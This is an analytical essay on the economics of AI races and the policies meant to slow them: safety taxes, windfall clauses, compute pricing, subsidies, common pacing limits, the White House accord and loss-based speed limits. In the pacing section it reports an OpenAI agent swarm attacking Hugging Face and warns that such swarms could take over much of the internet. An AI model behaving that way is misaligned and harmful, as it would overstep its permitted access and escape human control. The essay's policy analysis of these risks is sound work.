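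Reviews can get faster without getting worse. OpenAI now combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, and a company that releases models more often changes less each time. The reports are consistent with racing as the cause but do not establish it. That would take evidence that OpenAI skipped or rushed tests because a competitor was about to release a model.

Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule in October 2024, lengthening the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Anthropic says the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. That reason would make sense even for a company with no rivals, so the change is weak evidence of racing. The change also concerns how often Anthropic tests, not how long it tests a model before release.

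Governments can make a leading AI lab delay a release despite competition from other labs. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, then released it publicly on July 9. The case shows little about whether OpenAI would have waited on its own.

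### Grades and customers

Independent reviewers find safety practices weak across the industry. Anthropic received the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, a C+, and Axios notes that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute publishes these grades partly to counteract competition by making companies' reputations depend on safety. It also helped to fund Han and colleagues' model and the human experiment.

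Low grades alone do not show that racing causes companies to neglect safety. Companies might neglect it even without competition, because safety costs money and much of the harm would fall on others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are nearest the front and have the best grades, but they should have the worst if the pressure of a close race were the main cause. That ranking fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind, but the leaders may just have more money to spend on safety.

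Companies in the same race can also move in opposite directions. Since the previous index, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth place, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. The grades measure governance and openness as well as technical work, and eWEEK cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

A recent drop in AI companies' transparency scores is poor evidence that they became more secretive, and even poorer evidence that racing made them so. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. But the 2025 index also made several criteria stricter and added companies it had not scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI. The average was still 4 points higher than in 2023.

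IBM, which sells mostly to other businesses, scored highest. Business customers may want to know how a supplier built its model and what could go wrong, which gives the supplier a commercial reason to be open. Anthropic is a more important example because it is a leader in the race. It has the highest safety grade and, on Parekh's figures, the highest revenue of any developer in the race. Being more careful than its rivals has not kept it from attracting customers.

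Anthropic's success is the strongest commercial evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but one company's success cannot show that customers reward safety. Customers may buy Anthropic's models because the models write better code. They can also notice unreliable answers more easily than a small risk of catastrophe, so a company could earn their trust by making its answers more reliable while neglecting that risk.

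## Taxes, public contracts and shared winnings

A government could try to slow a race by making victory worth less or carelessness more expensive. Naudé and Dimitri propose doing both by taxing the team that builds AGI, at a higher rate the less friendly the AGI is to human interests. The government would score the AGI's friendliness, f, from 0 for the worst possible AGI to 1 for the best. In the simplest version, it would take a share t = 1 − f of the prize, so the owner of a perfectly friendly AGI would pay nothing.

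### A tax on dangerous AGI

The winner keeps only 1 − t of the prize, so a team expects at least to break even when

(1 − t) × a × x/(b + x + y) ≥ c × x

Dividing by x, as in the untaxed case, gives a competition coefficient of

(1 − t) × a/c − b

This reaches zero, and the team stops investing, when

t = 1 − b × c/a

In the earlier example, that rate is 80% for team 1 and 71% for team 2. The table assumes, as before, that each team maximizes its chance of winning without expecting a loss.

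| Tax | Who invests | Investment | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Team 1 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 50% on both teams | Team 1 | 0.30 | 24% |
| 50% on team 1 only | Team 2 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 80% on both teams | Nobody | 0 | 0% |

If team 1's AGI would score 0.5 and team 2's would score 1, only team 1 faces the tax. Its coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3, below team 2's 0.5, so the friendlier team takes the lead. The lead changes only if team 1's tax rate is above 30%. With a score of 0.75, team 1 would pay a quarter of its prize and stay ahead.

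If both teams wanted profit, the 50% tax on team 1 would not make it quit the race. Its chance of building AGI would fall from 18% to 6%, and team 2's would rise from 7% to 14%.

The tax can also change how careful a team chooses to be, although Naudé and Dimitri do not model that choice. In the earlier example of two identical teams, one skipped safety work, cut its costs by a tenth and drove the other out. A tax of just over 10% on the careless team would reverse the result. In general, a team with a perfect score gains by skipping safety work only if this cuts its costs by a larger percentage than it cuts its score.

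An ordinary profit tax would not change a company's break-even point if the company could deduct all its research costs and get a refund when it failed. A 50% tax, for example, would halve both its expected winnings and its expected costs.

### Who would measure friendliness, and when?

Naudé and Dimitri leave the friendliness score to the government without explaining how to calculate it, and nobody has a reliable way to do so. Even the Future of Life Institute's safety grades do not certify any particular model. A tax based on the score would also reward a company for building an AGI that only looked friendly in the government's tests.

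Setting the tax only after seeing how the AGI behaves would be worse. Suppose team 1's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody survives. If the AGI turns out to be harmless, the tax is zero, and if it causes the catastrophe, nobody is left to pay or collect the tax. The team therefore expects to pay nothing and invests as much as if its AGI were perfectly safe.

So the government would have to tax the estimated danger in advance. A 20% rate would lower team 1's coefficient from 0.8 to 0.6, but that would be far too little if most of the harm fell on other people. If a catastrophe did them harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, a 20% risk of it would mean an expected harm of twice the prize. Taking the whole prize would not cover that, and no team in the model would invest at such a rate. Naudé and Dimitri reject a ban on AGI research as infeasible, but their tax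 would amount to a ban if the AGI were dangerous enough, and a government would find it about as hard to enforce.

A winner as dominant as Naudé and Dimitri imagine might also refuse to pay. And a team might escape the tax because it works in another country, not because its AGI is friendly. In that case the tax lets the untaxed team win, however dangerous its AGI is. Naudé and Dimitri accepted that countries would eventually need to coordinate such taxes, but thought this was not urgent because only a handful of countries did most of the advanced research.

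### The taxes that politicians are proposing

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) collects options from US local, state and federal policy, including taxes on data centers, chips, AI revenue and windfall profits. These options are meant to raise money, make companies pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. None of them is like the tax described above, and none has a rate that depends on how safe an AI is.

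The same is true of the plans before the US Congress. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressives' proposals, which range from a tax on the energy data centers use to a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A token tax bill followed by September. Its revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

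A token tax would still affect the race, because it would reduce what companies earn from AI that falls short of AGI. In the Naudé–Dimitri model, this works like a smaller intermediate prize. When that prize was worth 0.4, team 1 invested 1.3. If a tax took half of it, team 1 would invest 1.05, and its chance of reaching AGI would fall only from 35% to 34%. The tax would not reduce the prize for AGI, so a larger share of a company's possible reward would depend on coming first.

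### Public contracts

Naudé and Dimitri's other main proposal is that governments buy advanced AI, which would create an intermediate prize. Governments could then insist on safety constraints. Some would be internal, such as limits on the AI's autonomy or a ban on giving it its own goals. Others would concern its relations with people, such as favoring AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, or requiring developers to test a system in a virtual world before connecting it to the real one.

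Naudé and Dimitri also argue that contracts could make companies work together. European Union law already provides for an "innovation partnership", in which a public authority and the firms it selects develop a new product under a collaborative agreement. They would like a coalition of governments to go further and lead the development of AGI, because they see AGI as a public good that needs only one successful effort, after which every country can benefit. They recognize that this would amount to nationalizing AGI.

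A company does much of the same research for the intermediate prize as for AGI, so a public contract for the intermediate prize also helps pay for AGI research and can undo the effect of a tax on AGI. In the earlier example, the intermediate prize raised team 1's coefficient from 0.8 to 1.3. A 50% tax on AGI lowers it by 0.5, so with both policies team 1 invests 0.8 and has a 32% chance of building AGI, the same as with neither policy.

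The combination would still favor friendlier teams. A copy of team 1 with a perfect score would pay no tax, keep its coefficient of 1.3 and beat the half-friendly team. But this advantage comes entirely from the tax, which depends on a score that nobody knows how to measure. A contract could also give friendlier teams some advantage if it paid only for systems that met its safety terms, but those terms would apply to the AI that the government bought, not to the AGI that the company later built with what it had learned. Paying for safety research that does little to advance AGI would avoid this problem, if officials could identify such research.

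### Paying the loser

An intermediate prize increases effort because a team has to invest to win it. A guaranteed payment to the loser reduces effort because it shrinks the difference between winning and losing. In a raffle, two equal companies each spend a quarter of that difference, so if the winner gets 100, guaranteeing the loser 60 cuts each company's spending from 25 to 10.

Someone has to provide the 60. The companies could instead agree in advance that the winner will give 20 of its 100 to the loser. The difference between winning and losing is then 80 − 20 = 60, so each company spends 15. Each expects a gain of 35 instead of 25, so both would sign the agreement purely out of self-interest.

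The payment must go to a fixed list of competitors. If any company could collect 60 by entering and losing, companies with no hope of building AGI would enter.

Paying losers reduces investment by companies that race for profit, but it may finance more investment by those that race for glory. The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model spend everything they can to win, so they would spend the loser's payment too. If an outsider guaranteed team 1 a payment of 0.2 whenever it failed, the team could invest 1.18 instead of 0.8 without expecting a loss, and its chance of AGI would rise to 34%.

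### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company would owe nothing unless it made such profits, so the promise would be cheap for companies that thought them unlikely. Bova and colleagues calculate the promise's effect on safety by adding it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity.

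Let q be the share that every company pledges. Let w measure how much companies mind the money going to good causes, where 0 means it is as good as winning the money themselves and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 1 − q × w to the winner. Winner and loser benefit equally from the donations, so they differ only over the part that the winner keeps. Enmity therefore falls from e to

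e × (1 − q)/(1 − q × w)

Take the earlier case of a leader A that is 0.2 ahead of B, with enmity of 0.5, and let w be 0.3.

| Share pledged | A's safety | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A doubles its expected payoff by promising to give away about two-thirds of its winnings, because the winnings are no longer likely to disappear in a disaster. Bova and colleagues show that the leader prefers the smallest clause that makes it completely safe whenever w is at most 1/(1 + the leader's original safety). Here that limit is 0.71, and above it A would rather keep its winnings and accept the risk of disaster.

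Companies could also sign before they know who will be ahead. Only a pledge of the whole windfall then guarantees complete safety, since the two best companies might turn out to be almost level. With two companies, µ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, such a pledge is worthwhile if w is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to 0.67 because the race without a pledge is more dangerous. Those five would sign even if each would rather a rival kept the money than see it donated.

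This result has several conditions:

- Everyone has to sign. If A alone pledged 68%, its safety would rise only to 0.55, because B would still be competing for a full prize. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined.
- Companies have to believe in the danger. A leader that is sure its AI is safe sees only the cost of the donation.
- The rivalry has to be about money, or about something else that a winner can divide. A company that wants to be the one that decides how people use AGI will not feel less hostile because a rival gives to charity.
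- The winner has to pay.

Bova and colleagues consider that last condition the largest concern because a company with a huge windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They argue that the clause is credible in one respect, because companies that learn each other's capabilities mid-race would rarely want to abandon the clause. But that argument applies only before anyone wins. Once A has safely built AGI, it gets 0.80 by paying and 1 by breaking its promise. If B expects this, the clause never lowers B's enmity, and A has to cut its safety to 0.40 as before.

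### What companies have pledged

Anthropic came closest to a windfall clause in October 2026, when it promised at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The pledge needed stockholders' approval. Anthropic puts the total share dedicated to the public good at roughly 20%, including earlier commitments (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

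Even if every competitor made and kept the same pledge, safety would improve only slightly. In the example above, a 5% pledge raises A's safety from 0.40 to 0.41, and a 20% pledge raises it to 0.47. Anthropic's promise also doesn't depend on what its rivals do, and the company will control the fund through a limited-liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Pollard and Grantham-Philips interviewed, thinks the pledge expresses an intention for the future "rather than an act now."

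Anthropic's seven co-founders have gone further and pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). The pledge weakens their financial reason to win, but it does not bind the company or its other shareholders.

Other plans would give the public a stake in several companies at once. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the federal government a 50% share in the leading companies (Bramwell, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*).

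A 50% public stake would not by itself slow the race. As a shareholder, the government would receive half the winnings and bear half the costs, so the company's break-even point would not move. But if the stake came with votes, a government that owned half of every leading lab could tell them all to slow down, and it would gain nothing from one lab beating another.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading the winnings through ordinary shareholding. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance, many foreign investors and some protection against expropriation. People in a rival country would have less to fear from losing if they owned part of the winner. But the managers who set the pace of research would still gain mainly when their own company won.

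The plans for a public stake remain proposals. Hornstein points out in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some big public pension funds will profit from the AI boom long before those plans take effect.

### The price of computing power

Governments can change the cost of the race more easily than the prize, because every competitor needs computing power. Some of the taxes on Ramzanali's list, such as a chip tariff, would make computing power more expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask whether that would make AI safer.

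Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that its AI causes no disaster rise with the computing power it spends on safety and change with performance:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

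The number θ measures how much harder a more capable AI is to make safe. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

If cheaper chips lead every developer to double both kinds of spending, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and the risk of disaster starts at 20%, the risk falls to 17% if θ is 0.5 but rises to 26% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues conclude that for identical developers, more expensive computing power makes AI safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, the cuts developers make to save money help safety more than they hurt it.

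Nobody knows θ for AGI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, but those chatbots were far weaker than today's. The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources make AGI safer in a small industry and more dangerous in a large one. The two tests could therefore give opposite results on whether a chip tax is right.

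### Subsidizing the careful developer

Jensen and colleagues find that when a government tries to make AI safer by subsidizing computing power for the most careful company, the policy often backfires. The careful company moves ahead, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to make up for the added danger.

They compared policies by letting one developer pay half price. Where θ was high, the best policy was usually to subsidize nobody. If the government did subsidize a developer, it did better to choose the one more productive at raising performance, because a bigger lead reduced the pressure on the company most likely to win. When the developers differed in how bad they thought a disaster would be, it was often better to subsidize the *less* worried one. That developer gives up more safety under pressure, so it gains more from a lead, while its more careful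 rival is less inclined to give up safety in response.

Subsidizing the careful company does work if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. It also works if the subsidy is so large that competitors can hardly compete, freeing the favored company to spend on safety. As that company's computing power becomes almost free, the risk in the model approaches zero. This result assumes a fixed prize for winning. A company that also wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would spend part of the subsidy on building it. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them mathematically.

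A government could instead tax unsafe development or subsidize safe development. According to Jensen and colleagues, a 2021 study by Han and colleagues finds that both can reduce risk, but that only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. Either policy requires officials to be able to tell safe development from unsafe development.

### A careful public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can make the race safer in some circumstances. Part of the benefit comes from lowering the average risk. If four companies each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a public project with a 5% risk joins the race with the same chance of winning as each company, the overall risk falls to 17%. If the project has a one-in-twenty chance of winning, the risk falls only to about 19%.

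The public project also makes private companies more careful, probably because losing to it is less bad for them than losing to another company. If a catastrophe is worth −1 and a safe loss is worth 0, losing to another company is worth −0.2 and losing to the public project is worth −0.05. A company has less to fear from slowing down if the developer that might overtake it is careful. This effect also depends on the project being close enough to the front to overtake a private company.

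A government could also use the project to keep other teams out of the race. In the Naudé–Dimitri model, team 1 stays out if its rivals invest at least 0.8, whether it wants to make a profit or to win. A public team with team 2's costs and abilities could invest that much if it did not have to break even. It would spend 0.4 for a 28% chance of AGI, an expected loss of 0.12. If AGI were worth $1 trillion, the team would spend $400 billion and expect to lose $120 billion. The government would then control the only project in the race and could decide how careful to be without pressure from rivals.

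No government is doing this at the frontier, where Benaich's three leaders are all companies. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a model similar to the cautious public project, but those leaders would have no reason to slow down for Switzerland unless it got much closer to them.

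## Common limits on how fast companies develop

Taxes and shared winnings change what a company gains by coming first, whereas a common rule limits how fast every competitor may develop, so no company falls behind by obeying it. Gan compares such a rule with restraint by a single company in a scenario with three labs. If the labs race, they pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, but under a common rule they would take 69 months.

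### Alone or together

The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research that makes AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and quadrupling the amount used for capabilities research only doubles its speed. Cutting the capabilities share from 50% to 25% therefore delays a lab by only about four months.

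In this model, running powerful AI is dangerous, and so is each step to more powerful AI. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three labs lose everything. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later stage. In the main example, a year of it cuts the hazard rate by 64%. A slower lab is exposed to these dangers for more months, but it knows more about safety at each stage.

If there is no catastrophe, each lab owns a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. A lab's expected payoff is

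chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (1 + 3 × chance of winning)

where the discount is 0.25% a month. The table applies this formula to Gan's scenario.

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All race, with 50% of computing power in research | 75% | 0.48 each |
| One lab cuts research to 0.06%, and the others adjust | 57% | 0.38 for the lab that cuts |
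| A common rule holds all three to 0.06% | 6% | 1.59 each |
| One lab breaks that rule and goes back to 50% | 40% | 2.24 for the lab that breaks it |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The rule more than triples every lab's payoff, but each lab would do even better by breaking it while the others obeyed. A voluntary pledge to develop at the common speed would therefore not last.

A lab that holds back alone cuts its chance of winning from a third to about 1%, and the industry's risk falls by 27% as much as it would under the common rule. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own AI becoming safer, which would lower the risk from 75% to 61% even if the two rivals ignored the lab's restraint. The rivals respond by cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, which lowers the risk by another four points.

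The rivals slow down because each now wins about half the time instead of a third, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three labs, if the prize were worth less than three times the basic business, the others would speed up when one lab slowed down slightly.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single firm can do. They find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. The two models give the same direction for this effect in Gan's main example, but they differ in how one firm's restraint changes a rival's incentives. In Gan's formula, one lab's caution raises everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion whether a rival speeds up or slows down, so it gives the rival no extra reason to be careful. In the other model, a firm probably has less reason to rush when the firm that might beat it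 is careful.

The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models do. The 27% is therefore probably too low for labs that can watch each other and have some mutual trust. But a lab would have to make a promise it could not later drop, and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause.

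### Two reasons to hurry

Labs in Gan's model race because they want the prize and because they ignore most of the danger they create for one another (the hazard externality). To separate the two reasons, we can look at what a racing lab loses by arriving a month later. Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it expects to get if there is no catastrophe. The wait itself lowers it by another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%.

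The lab's own AI accounts for only a third of the industry's danger. The lab will therefore accept a month's delay alone only if the same delay by all three labs would raise the chance of survival by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, in relative terms. Under a common rule, each lab's odds of winning stay the same and the delay makes all three labs safer, so a gain of 0.25% is enough.

| Motives at work | Gain in survival needed for a month's delay | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
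|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed before the externality, but only 39% if it is removed after. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as easy to tempt with a prize. Neither figure alone measures the contest's contribution, so Gan averages the two, which gives 65%.

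In a second case, racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, and the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The rule is also less strict, with 0.72% of computing power in research and a stretch of about 48 months. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 44% on average. Policies that shrink the prize therefore look more useful than policies that make labs pay for the risk they impose when the danger is very high, but less useful in the milder case.

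More competitors strengthen both motives. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on research, with a 53% risk of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the maximum possible because the other 5% is set aside for safety, with an 81% risk. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given research share is the same regardless of the number of labs.

### If labs published everything

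In Gan's model, labs would slow to the common pace without any rule if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities. They would then share a single frontier, so speeding up would not help any lab win. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's AI, and the lab would have to take into account all the danger this added.

Real publication would fall short of this. A company that publishes a few months late has a head start until then, and research kept private brings back the contest. Foreign rivals would also read the findings. The model covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, so it leaves out what criminals or terrorists might do with published methods.

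The contest also continues if a lab announces how good its AI is without explaining how the AI was built. As earlier sections showed, the announcement may even make a close rival speed up.

### What the numbers depend on

Four of the main inputs come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies, and a guess that government risk limits would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan also assumes the size of the prize and fits the strength of the contest to an assumed research share of 50%. The model therefore can't show that the prize motivates real labs, only how strongly it must motivate them if the other assumptions are right.

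For some inputs, no strength of contest makes the labs choose 50%:

- **The stretch lasts less than about 13 months.** Speeding up then avoids so many dangerous months that labs prefer either to race flat out or to slow almost to a stop. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, so part of that range lies where the fit fails. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, labs facing a 9- or 12-month stretch spend the maximum of 95%.
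- **The risk at full speed is below about 12%.** Labs would then spend more than 50% on research even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a race at full speed.
- **Most of the danger comes from running AI rather than improving it.** The fit fails when this share is above about 79%, because a slower lab is exposed for longer.

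Delay helps only if safety research is productive. If the research produced nothing, slowing down would only add months of danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The 69-month delay also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over that time. That seems very unlikely, and with slower growth such a strict rule would delay AI for much longer.

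Gan's rule is the best for the labs' profits, but it doesn't account for patients who would benefit from earlier medical advances or people outside the labs who would die in a catastrophe. A government that valued early benefits might allow a delay of at most 12 months. The best rule within that limit puts 7.7% of computing power into research and leaves a 47% risk.

### Calls for pacing in 2026

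At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei discussed a pause that every competitor would join. By autumn, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should instead keep training AI but improve it more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

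Amodei thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because AI was then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling more powerful systems. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gan's result also depends on researchers being able to use the extra time to make AI safer.

The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to do regardless of what its rivals do. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first step is the only one a company can take alone. It doesn't slow anyone down, but is meant to let others check whether a company keeps a later promise about how fast it develops AI.

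*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the call. Over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in an open letter to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning. Gan's model gives this objection some support. An equal limit preserves whatever lead a company has when the limit begins, and the labs' payoffs rise steeply. Support from the leading companies therefore does not prove that a particular limit serves the public.

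A common limit on development speed doesn't have to keep newcomers out. Without a limit, a fourth lab makes the other three race harder, which is a safety reason to exclude it. If a limit binds every company, a newcomer can't speed up the race, and the only safety reason left to exclude it is the danger of its own AI. A rule with high fixed costs, such as an expensive audit, could still shut out small companies by accident.

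### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of five AI companies and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signing for his company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
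- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might follow, but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for breaking it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A private audit might help a company find its mistakes, but it can't reassure rivals who never see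 the results.

The accord does not limit speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. It could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking computing power from customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

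If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the labs' old speed. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. This risk compensation, which also appears in earlier models, cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Gan does not try to measure how well the audits would work.

### Using prediction error as a speed limit

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to measure the speed that a common rule would limit. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is when it predicts text, which companies train it to do in a first stage called pretraining. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures and proposes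 the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

Under this proposal, all labs would adopt the same series of limits on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. This resembles the pacing rule in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms advance only as fast as safety does.

OpenAI's figures also show how soon a lab could reach a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Reaching a limit 0.05 below the current level would take more than two years at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own code, so a common limit would need test data that every lab could use and none could train on.

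A lab can also make an AI much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability, and o3 scored 149.

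Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. It could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was relaxed. A useful limit would therefore also have to cover what a model can do after all its training, even though capability tests are less precise and go out of date.

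### What to limit and how to check it

The proposals differ in what they limit, who could check compliance, and whether competitors may agree to them without a law. US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or output, but courts weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements under a test called the rule of reason. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this test to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards.

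| Proposal | What it limits | Who could check | Could companies agree without a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | The size of training runs, or a lab's total resources | Inspectors, in data centers they know about | Risky, since it resembles a limit on output |
| Limit on research share | The speed of research | Evaluators inside the company | Risky, though rivals could defend it as a safety standard |
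| Limit on loss | Capability after pretraining | Evaluators with the model and shared test data | Uncertain; safer if each lab adopts it separately |
| License | Training or release without permission | A government agency | No agreement needed, since the government decides |
| Audits | Careless practices | Internal and outside auditors | Probably, if they concern safety |
| Disclosure | Nothing directly, but rivals and governments can respond | Outside evaluators | Probably, if it leaves out prices and business plans |

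**Compute caps** are the easiest limits to check from outside, because outsiders can track chips and electricity use. But they weaken as training becomes more efficient. If better methods let a lab train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a cap on the size of training runs would have to fall by 90% to have the same effect. For this reason, a commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss to compute as a measure. A cap on a lab's total computing power would be harder to avoid, but it could also reduce safety research, as in the models of compute pricing.

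Gan's rule would limit the share of computing power that goes to research, but compliance with the strictest limit would be very hard to check. If the rule allowed 0.06% and one lab secretly used 1%, that lab would finish about 23 months early and raise its chance of winning from 33% to 74%. Inspectors would have to notice the misuse of one chip in a hundred. With the looser limit of 7.7%, an extra percentage point gains a lab less than a month. The looser limit leaves far more risk, but it may still be the better choice in practice because it is much easier to enforce.

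Either version would work only if companies revealed how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they disclose this, as well as how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

**Licensing** can stop a company that would ignore a pledge, but its effect depends on what needs a license. If only releases need one, a lab can keep improving an internal model while it waits, as OpenAI could when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Licensing training would slow the race more directly. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. A risk cap would adapt to changes in technology better than a fixed limit on computing power,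 but it would depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

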